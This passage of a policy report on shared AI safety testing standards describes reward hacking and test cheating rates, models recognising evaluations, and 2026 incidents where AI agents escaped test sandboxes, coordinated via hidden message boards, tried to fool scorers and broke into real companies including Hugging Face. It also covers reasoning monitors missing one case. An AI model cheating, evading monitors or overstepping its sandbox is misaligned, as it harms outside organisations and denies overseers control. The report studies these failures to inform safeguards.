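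Most changes made less difference than the pilot would suggest. Extra instructions to reason had no significant effect on success, and neither did removing one of the agent's tools, perhaps because the two main tools could do many of the same things. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), hardly helped. More randomness in the output worsened one model's results but not the other's. The choice of task collection mattered most, so a protocol that fixes every minor setting but lets each country choose its own tasks would fail to control the biggest source of variation, at least for these two models.

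Results also depended heavily on the number of attempts. On 57% of the Intercode tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, and for the other model the figure was 49%. A laboratory that tried each of these tasks only once would have recorded a success or a failure partly by luck.

In the other set of tests, agents faced requests to commit fraud and situations in which they might leak private information, in English and eight other languages. Average pass rates were about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. Agents failed for unsafe behavior, but also for refusing a harmless task or being unable to carry it out, so a regulator couldn't tell from the pass rate alone whether an agent was dangerous or just incompetent. In English, around 30% of the harmless tasks ended in an execution failure.

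Two AI judges also disagreed with the human scorers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The AI judges were usually more lenient, but both were stricter in Mandarin. Human scorers would also disagree with each other on some cases, such as whether an agent can safely send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before running the test.

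### A worked example

Suppose two countries both require extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 25% of a set of 100 hacking tasks. One model solves ten of the tasks every time, has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 50 others, and never solves the remaining 40.

Country A allows one attempt per task. The model solves 10 + 50 × 0.1 = 15 tasks on average, so it is below the threshold and needs no extra safeguards.

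Country B allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds. The chance of at least one success on a task of the middle kind is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With ten attempts, the model solves about 10 + 50 × 0.65, or 43 tasks, which is well above the threshold, and both countries have followed the rule as written.

Country B's method is better for judging what a determined hacker could do, since a hacker can keep trying, but it would be badly misleading for accidents. The hospital agent from Section 1 handles a long order correctly 95% of the time, so it would almost certainly get any order right at least once in ten attempts and score close to 100%, even though in practice it gets only one attempt at a patient's order. If the test instead required ten correct orders in a row, the agent would succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). With a required score of 90%, the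 agent would pass on its average of 95% but fail on runs of ten. A shared protocol therefore needs one scoring rule for dangerous abilities and another for reliability.

Whether an agent passes a safety test can also depend on who scores it. If human scorers find that an agent acted unsafely in 40 of 200 runs, its rate of unsafe behavior is 20%. An AI judge that misses a quarter of those cases reports 15%. If the developer's limit is between 15% and 20%, the agent fails when humans score it but passes when the AI does.

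Real tests have produced larger swings than these. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a test in which the safe way of doing a task keeps failing and a harmful shortcut works. Claude 4 Sonnet used the shortcut 12.2% of the time when it had an obviously bad name and 47.1% of the time when the name sounded harmless, even though the model had the same information about the consequences. Under a 20% limit, the model would have passed only the first version of the test.

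Scoring rules made an even bigger difference to METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long people need for the same task. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test and extracted hidden solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR considered neither figure reliable.

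### One yardstick for cheating

Developers usually test their own models with their own tests, so a difference in scores can come from the models or the tests. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic addressed this problem by each running its internal safety tests on the other's public models. An outside tester can run the same tests on models from across the industry.

Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public tracker of safety test results on 1 December. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least often, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus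 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Differences that large would be hard to see in the companies' frameworks. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own study of cheating and concluded that the behaviour depends a good deal on the details of a model's training, as well as on the model's general ability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If so, two models from one company could cheat at quite different rates under the same framework, and a standard that certifies companies could miss cheating that a test of each model would catch.

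The order also changes with the hazard. In Gray Swan's test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file, attackers succeeded only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against two other Google models, but 94.3% of the time against an Nvidia model. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's tests, but that doesn't seem to have biased this result in its favor. Gray Swan also does private work for AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself and has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

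Other measures of cheating give quite different rates. The non-profit Center for AI Safety has a benchmark called CheatBench. Among the CheatBench results reported in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest rate, at 11%, and Grok's is 78%. The AI Security Institute's rates for five earlier models ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%.

Testers define cheating differently. CheatBench leaves a ready-made answer where the model will find it and does not forbid using it. The AI Security Institute counts only actions that the rules explicitly prohibit or that go outside the task's scope. Copying an answer that the model was not told to leave alone would therefore count as cheating in CheatBench, but might not under the Institute's definition. The Institute also treats its rates as minimums because its automated monitor may miss cases.

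A model's results can vary widely even within a single benchmark. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports that in September's CheatBench results an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and 100% of knowledge-work tasks such as writing reports. The second figure is the relevant one for a hospital choosing a model to write discharge summaries, and an overall average would obscure it.

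The Claude models cheated far less than Grok in both Gray Swan's tests and CheatBench. A buyer choosing between models may find that shared result more useful than either percentage.

### From test scores to accidents

A cheating rate is the share of runs in which a model cheated on tests designed to give it the chance. The number of accidents also depends on how often such chances come up in real use, and on how much harm follows. Suppose one model cheats 0.8% of the time and meets 1,000 chances a day because people use it more, while another cheats 8% of the time and meets 50. The first cheats about eight times a day and the second about four, even though the first did better on the test.

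Even a model with a low score may cheat often. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the target should be very close to zero, since agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, if each is independent.

These scores are good evidence that models differ, but weak evidence of how many accidents a common test would prevent, because nobody has yet published a comparison of them with accident rates for the same models.

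Frameworks have a similar weakness, because a company can publish a strict policy and not follow it. The AI Safety Index's panel thought that reassuring statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct, and it called stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice. This is the judgement of seven people, some of them prominent critics of the industry. A better check would compare what a framework required before a particular release with what the company did.

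### Models that recognise a test

Even a common test is weaker if models can detect that they are being tested. In a pre-release test, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this awareness of testing as one of several changes that make models harder to oversee.

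Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its own audits to see whether the model acted on the possibility that it was being tested, rather than only considering it. An AI judge concluded that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice in 43% of the model's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic did not say whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

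There is some evidence that models behave better in real use than in tests, contrary to the natural fear that they behave well only while someone is watching. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being tested, which found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. In the network's joint exercise, one agent agreed to create a false identity and apply for a US Social Security number, and remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly. It may have complied because it believed nothing was at stake. That belief can have serious consequences when it is mistaken, as the break-ins of 2026 showed.

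OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. A test that models recognise as a test may therefore rank them in roughly the right order but give the wrong level of risk. The ranking is enough for a buyer comparing two products, but it is much less help to a regulator who has set a limit of, say, 1%, because a model's test rate and real rate could fall on opposite sides of the limit.

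Developers also have a stronger reason to train models for a test that many countries share, since passing it could give them access to every major market. A model can learn to avoid the 25 known ways of cheating without becoming less likely to cheat in other ways. Testers can keep the tasks secret and replace them often, but then scores from different years are not comparable. Exam boards deal with this by repeating a few old questions in each new exam. AI testers could do the same, as long as the old questions are not in the training data.

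## What the 2026 break-ins during AI tests show

In 2026, AI agents in hacking tests entered the systems of real organisations. Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. As in the government tests described in Section 4, the models ran with reduced safeguards. Nobody intended the break-ins, so they count as accidents. Much of the evidence comes from the developers, who have reputations to protect and, in OpenAI's case, a lawsuit to defend.

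### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The problem had started in training two months earlier. Agents that were supposed to work alone found they could leave notes for each other in a shared service for installing software, and by 26 May some had used the same service to get onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both in late May. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next security incident didn't know about the notes or how much the agents' communication mattered.

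On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking test. They advised that the test could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July, after the software service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, told the service's maker about the flaw, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

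A day later, agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data.

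The agents were mostly trying to cheat. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got the flags, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

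Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment apart from free use of its models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine the training incidents in May or OpenAI's investigation. The independent evidence therefore covers what the agents did in July, but OpenAI is the only source for how its staff handled the earlier warnings.

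### One open connection at a shared testing company

Anthropic began checking its own tests two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day the company had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, while preparing files for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

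All four happened in test environments built by one company, Irregular, which has offices in Israel and the United States. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The consequences varied:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** entered a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. Its reasoning identified the company as real, but it carried on as if the company were part of the exercise.
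- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software in a public repository. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that the model then broke into.
- **An internal research model** entered another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

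Irregular's other customers had the same problem. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had entered a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. This case was separate from the Hugging Face one, and OpenAI (2026) describes both it and a British case discussed below. Meta confirmed on 5 August that its model had exploited a weakness in an outside service, and The News reported that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google's case emerged on 18 September. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May and stopped each time after recognising that the companies were real.

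The companies do not agree on whether their models were at fault. In July Anthropic said its cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which means failing to make a model behave as its developer intends. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now also blames recklessness and biased reasoning. Google does not consider its cases misalignment, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* Gemini may well have behaved better, but outsiders can't check because Google has not disclosed which version it was testing.

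### Checks that could have prevented the break-ins

In the Irregular cases, someone should have confirmed before each run that the test environment could not reach the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to do this. Neither Anthropic's July report nor OpenAI's post about Irregular mentions a written standard that already required it. ISO/IEC 27001, a general information-security standard, includes a control on separating networks but doesn't require AI testers to verify isolation before every run.

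Irregular normally runs its own check that a fictional target doesn't share its name with a real company, and it attributed the lapse to "human oversight", according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. So at least one safeguard failed because nobody applied it. A written standard would have had the same weakness unless someone checked that testers followed it.

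A check on isolation would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had tested its isolated environment and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Monitoring had a better chance of preventing it. OpenAI already ran automatic monitors over the reasoning that many of its models write during training, but not over these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Staff would still have had to act on the alert, and in June they let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause a run within 30 minutes of the most severe alerts unless they can show the alert is false.

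Monitoring a model's written reasoning can also fail. When Anthropic tried its new reasoning monitors on the three main incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. If a common standard had required only reasoning monitors, every developer could have missed the same kind of accident.

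Broken or impossible tasks were a risk factor in both companies' tests. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly had impossible tasks, and in at least two of Anthropic's cases the model went looking online after it couldn't reach its simulated target. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it. That will be harder than checking that the target can be reached, because, as METR points out, it isn't always easy to tell whether a particular software flaw can be exploited. Testers could also give agents a way to report that a task is broken, which would help even when the testers haven't spotted the problem in advance.

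Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access for a test that started on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. It listed the networks they could attack but did not tell them what they could do on the open internet. It later identified 19 events that went beyond the scope of the test, two of them by an OpenAI model. A rule against internet access would have prohibited this test. Irregular, quoted in CyberScoop, argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, since real attackers have it. A useful standard would therefore have to require proof of isolation for closed tests, and explicit limits and live monitoring for tests with internet access.

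### How the lessons travelled

| | What failed | Had another developer already met the fault? | How the news spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Isolation, through unknown software flaws; monitoring; response to warnings | No outside case is known, but OpenAI had seen similar behaviour in May | Nearly eight weeks from the first sighting to the alert that exposed the attack; public two days later |
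| Anthropic, four cases | Irregular's setup; checks by both companies | The January case is the earliest disclosed | Anthropic told Irregular three days after finding the first cases |
| Google, three companies | Irregular's setup | Yes, Anthropic, but nobody had noticed | Irregular told Google in late July; public in September |
| OpenAI and Meta at Irregular | Irregular's setup | Probably, though neither company has published the date of its case | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July; both cases public by 5 August |
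| UK AI Security Institute | Unclear limits on internet use | Different fault, though OpenAI's warning was public | The institute told OpenAI six days after detecting the activity |

The longest delays were in detecting the problems. The British institute noticed its problem after three days because its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. OpenAI took 11 days, counted from 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet. Google's cases went unnoticed for about two months, and Anthropic's January case for about seven. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests had finished. Two of the organisations it contacted in July hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

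The fault at Irregular took a long time to detect, but the companies then shared information about it fairly quickly. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search, Anthropic's findings reached Irregular within three days, and Irregular told OpenAI two days after that. Irregular then fixed the fault for its other customers. The developers compete with each other, and no common reporting rule required them to share this information.

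The clearest failure to pass on a lesson was inside OpenAI. In late May, one team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the people who restarted the tests in July did not understand how serious this was. Both groups worked for the same company under the same rules, so differences between companies or countries can't explain the failure.

Google told the three companies and the federal authorities about the break-ins but chose not to tell the public because, it said, there had been no damage. It confirmed them only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google's silence probably did little harm to other developers, since Irregular had already told the relevant ones about the fault. But for about seven weeks, the public record made the problem look smaller than Google and Irregular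 knew it was.

### Unshared lessons or new abilities?

Break-ins at several companies within months fit the explanation that developers were failing to share lessons. If that were the main cause, there should also be cases where one developer understood a fault before another suffered from it. No such case is public for the fault at Irregular. A warning about Anthropic's January break-in could have protected Google in May, but only if someone had found the break-in in time. A duty to report incidents doesn't help with incidents nobody has noticed, but a duty to search test logs might.

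An earlier warning from OpenAI could have made some difference. If it had told other developers in late May what its agents were doing, and Anthropic had reacted as quickly as it did in July, Anthropic would have found the open connection by early June, about seven weeks sooner. That would have been too late for the January and April cases and for most or all of Google's, but it could have prevented any break-ins in June and July. Sharing the warning might also have prevented the Hugging Face attack, if doing so had made OpenAI's own leaders take it seriously.

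A simpler explanation is that the models had become capable enough for old weaknesses to cause accidents. Anthropic has run hacking tests since February 2025, and the earliest break-in it has disclosed is from January 2026. An open connection does little harm if a model stops after a few minutes, but the runs in Anthropic's cases lasted between 10 and 34 hours. OpenAI's agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's makers knew about. Any developer with models that capable could have had a similar accident, regardless of what its rivals had told it.

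The Irregular cases mostly involved basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and an ordinary check would have found the open connection, so new AI abilities can't fully explain the break-ins. Irregular thought that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind. The general danger was also public by the end of July. The Decoder reported that METR had recently documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Developers had some reason to expect trouble but had not yet brought their test environments up to the standard they applied to their products.

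A third factor was that four competing developers used the same supplier, Irregular, and so had the same fault. A flawed common standard could spread a fault in the same way. But sharing a supplier also meant that one company could repair the fault for all four developers.

The best support for common standards is the apparent confusion between the developers and Irregular about how the tests should run. Sabin cites a person familiar with the matter who said they were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and Anthropic likewise blamed a misunderstanding with its partner. This difference in practice between organisations seems to have contributed directly to accidents, although the evidence for it is one anonymous source and one company's account. A shared test protocol could have specified whether the connection should be open and who had to check it.

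There is less evidence that racing was a cause. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and that it froze changes for about a month to repair them. That suggests haste, but doesn't show that competition caused it. After the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some tests and training, even though their competitors could have used the time to get ahead.

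These cases provide little evidence about the effects of divergent national rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are all American companies, so differences in law between countries can't account for differences between them. Only the British case clearly tested communication across a border. The institute took six days to tell OpenAI, longer than Irregular took to notify its customers, but a single case can't show that the border caused the delay.

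### Why incident counts cannot settle the question

These break-ins are difficult to count. The open connection at Irregular could count as one incident, since there was one fault, or as four, since it affected four developers. The companies' own counts add up to nine, with four at Anthropic, three at Google, and one each at OpenAI and Meta. An Irregular spokesperson said that Google's cases were not "a materially separate incident", according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Anthropic counts four attacks on one company as a single incident, whereas Google's three cases involved three companies.

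Public databases have the same problem. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page lists Meta's case once. The OECD's incident monitor, whose summaries are written by AI, covers it in at least three entries. *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) combines it with cases at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the outside company's systems, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes apparently the same event and reports no damage. That difference could determine whether the event counts as an incident or only a hazard under the OECD's definitions in Section 1.

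The number of known break-ins also depends on how carefully companies search and whether they disclose what they find. Anthropic's total rose from three to four when it searched more carefully, and Google's public total would have stayed at zero if no journalist had asked. A company that never reads its logs can report no break-ins even if some occurred. News stories also introduce errors. Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* called Google's May cases the first documented break-ins of this kind by an AI system, although Anthropic had already disclosed its January case.

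Calculating the accident rates proposed in Section 1 requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of test runs. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the total was between 10,000 and 100,000, then between 0.7% and 7% of the agents took part, and even the lower figure is more than 100 times Anthropic's rate.

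OpenAI's 700 agents recruited each other, so they were part of one event rather than 700 independent failures. The tasks and the time allowed also differed between the companies, and Anthropic's first search missed some of the relevant runs. The counts therefore don't show that OpenAI's models were 100 times as dangerous as Anthropic's. Most other companies have published even less, so nobody can say whether developers that followed stricter practices had fewer break-ins for the same amount of testing.

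### What a common report would record

A shared reporting format could fix some of this. These cases suggest what it would need to include:

| Information | Why it would help |
|---|---|
| Dates of the fault, the event, its discovery and each notification | Separates slow detection from slow sharing |
| Who supplied the test environment | Shows when several developers' cases have one cause |
| The intended isolation, the actual isolation and who last checked it | Exposes misunderstandings between developers and testers |
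| The model's version, instructions and disabled safeguards | Lets others look for the same conditions in their own tests |
| Actual harm and near misses, recorded separately | Captures warnings such as those at OpenAI in May and June |
| The number and length of similar runs, and how the company searched them | Allows investigators to estimate a rate |
| The suspected cause, with any later revisions | Keeps an early diagnosis from becoming permanent |

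The entry for near misses is probably the most important for preventing accidents, and also the hardest to enforce. If companies had to report only actual harm, OpenAI might have had nothing to report when its agents first got online. A rule that covered every odd action by an agent would produce thousands of reports, too many to read. A workable rule would require a report whenever an agent crosses a boundary that its testers meant to keep closed, whether or not it does any harm outside.

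There have been several attempts to agree on a reporting format. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) proposes 29 criteria that countries could share while keeping their own laws. California and New York have coordinated their definitions (see Section 4). METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. This resembles how aviation handles accidents and near misses.

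Developers are writing their own reporting rules. OpenAI published a reporting framework in September along with six cases it hadn't disclosed before, and Anthropic is setting up a regular process with its own criteria for what to report and when. Both are better than not reporting, but if the two companies choose different thresholds, readers will again be unable to tell whether the one with more reports had more accidents or disclosed more of them. Developers in different countries still have no single format they must all use.

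### The legal aftermath

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June could matter a good deal to the case, because the company has already conceded that, with hindsight, some of them should have led to an earlier response. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) had written to Meta in August to question its containment and how it authorised tests with reduced safeguards. The White House accord on AI controls and audits followed in September.

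Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. The companies may rely on the AI Act's disputed research exemption, which covers testing and development before a model goes on the market but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that it meant to test its model in a simulation, and the Commission could respond that the model reached real systems. The exemption also looks harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack and was already on sale, than for the internal research model that did most of the damage.

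The reported European investigations concern the two companies that have published the most about their break-ins. Their cases were also among the most serious, so regulators are not necessarily punishing companies for being open. But a developer may think they are when deciding how much to disclose next time. METR acknowledged a similar worry, that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again, and took this into account when editing. Making reporting compulsory and penalising concealment more heavily than the incident itself could reduce this problem.

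## What common safety standards did in other industries

AI's accident record is too short and patchy to show whether common standards work, but several older industries have decades of accidents and standards to study. Technology usually improved while the standards were spreading, so the most useful studies separate the two effects by comparing similar ships, plants or workplaces with and without a standard.

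### Ships and the countries that register them

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country must inspect the ship and enforce safety rules on board. Some countries, known as open registers, accept owners from anywhere. Critics call them flags of convenience. Changing flags is mostly paperwork for an owner, so shipping is the closest parallel to the fear that AI developers will move to countries with lax rules.

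Alderton and Winchester (2002), in *Flag states and safety*, compared the rates of ship accidents, which the industry calls casualties, under different flags. They took 3,194 casualties to cargo-carrying ships between 1997 and 1999, divided each country's yearly total by the number of ships in its non-fishing fleet, and averaged the three years. Flags of convenience had a worse record than national registers, though they varied a good deal among themselves. The newer, faster-growing ones, including Cambodia and Belize, were the most likely to have poor records, and some seemed to attract owners by advertising how little they required.

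This formula adjusts for the size of a fleet but not for its age. Suppose new ships have one casualty per 100 ships a year and old ships have four, whatever their flag. A register whose fleet is 80% new will have a rate of 1.6, and one whose fleet is 40% new will have a rate of 2.8, even though neither register makes any ship more dangerous. But age isn't purely a confounder, since a lenient register may attract old ships that a strict one would reject.

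Two other problems are that countries record very different shares of their ships' accidents, and that the research's sponsor, the International Transport Workers' Federation, decides which registers count as flags of convenience and campaigns against them.

The pattern may also have changed since the 1990s. *Global risk exposure* (2020) estimates the money at risk from shipping accidents, and traditional flags are among the groups with the highest estimates per ton of shipping. *When assessing the quality of a flag State’s performance* (2026), from the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), argues that the distinction between open and traditional registers is unhelpful. The ICS represents shipowners, many of whom use open registers, but the variation that Alderton and Winchester found gives its argument some support.

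Most of these countries had signed the same main safety treaties, but they differed in how strictly they enforced them. Sabine Knapp's *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety* (2007), a thesis on shipping accidents, describes a large body of international law with few means of enforcing it, which lets substandard ships compete with sound ones. Signing the same treaties had therefore not given every flag the same safety record.

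### Inspections by the ports that ships visit

A ship has to enter ports to earn money, whatever flag it flies. Countries use these visits to inspect foreign ships and detain the dangerous ones until the owner repairs them, a practice called port state control. European countries began coordinating their inspections in 1982, and other regions followed.

Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, combined 183,819 inspections over six years with casualty records from three sources. They found that inspections had a measurable effect on the probability of a very serious casualty, such as the loss of a ship or a death, but not on milder ones. *Global risk exposure* estimates that ships avoid yearly accident costs equal to 25% to 40% of the value at risk, or very roughly $3 billion to $7 billion, and treats this as a reason to keep inspecting.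 That estimate comes from a model, so it is less certain than a count of accidents.

The main confounder is that ports choose to inspect ships that look dangerous. Those ships would have had more accidents than others anyway, so a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected ships could make inspections look useless or even harmful. Comparing ships can also miss part of the benefit, because an owner who expects an inspection may repair a ship that is never inspected.

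Inspectors do not apply the treaties uniformly. Knapp found that differences in how often the regional regimes detained ships mostly reflected the ports and how they handled defects, not necessarily the ships' age, size, flag or owner. A ship that one port detains might be allowed to sail from another, much as the same AI model would have passed a reading test in one government laboratory and failed it in two others. In *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections*, Knapp and Franses (2008) also noted that inspecting bodies do not coordinate, so they inspect the same ships repeatedly. They called for harmonised databases.

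So inspections appear to have reduced the worst accidents even though inspectors disagreed about what to detain. This is an argument for starting outside checks on AI before every country agrees on the details.

### Near misses and national audits in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. In this case, one company understood a hazard before another suffered from it. The search in Section 6 found no such case among the AI break-ins.

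The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by funding a shared system for reporting near misses, which opened in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. The FAA also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

It is hard to say how many crashes the shared reports prevented. After the same accident, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, which would have reduced this type of crash even without the reports. The number of reports doesn't help measure the effect either, because reporting is voluntary and can rise because pilots trust the system more.

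Countries also check each other's aviation regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, began mandatory audits of national regulators in 1999. ICAO cannot punish a country that does badly, but other countries can restrict that country's airlines. If the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration finds that a foreign regulator falls short of ICAO standards, that country's airlines cannot add new routes to the United States. Mexico was under this restriction from 2021 to 2023, which gave its airlines a strong reason to want a better regulator.

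It is difficult to show that better audit scores lead to fewer accidents. Rich countries tend to have well-staffed regulators, but they also tend to have newer aircraft and better airports. ICAO audits nearly every country, so there is no good comparison group of unaudited countries.

### Boiler codes

In 1838 the US Congress required inspections of steamboat boilers but did not define what inspectors should check, and deadly explosions continued. A stronger law in 1852 required pressure tests and gave federal inspectors the power to license engineers. John Burke's history *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) credits the second law with reducing deaths, but it did not end them. The steamboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865 and killed more than 1,100 people.

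Factory boilers stayed largely outside these laws. North America had about 1,300 to 1,400 boiler explosions a year around 1910. A 1905 explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and led the state to write detailed boiler rules. Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers then faced different requirements in different states, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code, with a first edition dated 1914. States and cities gradually wrote it into law.

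Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, even though boilers ran at higher pressures. The code probably contributed to the decline, but steel also improved over the same period and many factories replaced steam engines with electric motors. Insurers had also been inspecting boilers since the 1860s and had good reason to refuse to cover dangerous ones. Comparing explosion rates in states that adopted the code early and late would provide better evidence of its effect than the national trend.

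Massachusetts had strict rules before there was a common standard, so the safety benefit did not depend on every state having the same rule. A shared code made compliance cheaper for manufacturers and meant other states didn't have to write their own. Both effects may have helped strict rules spread.

### A chemical industry programme with mixed results

The American chemical industry introduced its Responsible Care programme in 1988 (Haight, Yorio and colleagues, *Safety Management Systems*, 2014), four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and safe plant operation. In its early years, the programme did not require outside checks or set explicit penalties for members that fell short.

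Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996 and measured their performance by toxic emissions, adjusted for how harmful each chemical is. Members of the programme were improving more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied the years 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

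The same two economists got the opposite result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. This result is more relevant here than the pollution results because common AI standards are meant to prevent accidents.

Both sets of estimates must account for the fact that companies chose whether to join. To do this in the accident study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used pressure from pollution regulators, which made companies more likely to join but, they assumed, had no direct effect on accidents. If that pressure also made managers more careful in general, the study's estimate of how much Responsible Care reduced accidents is too high.

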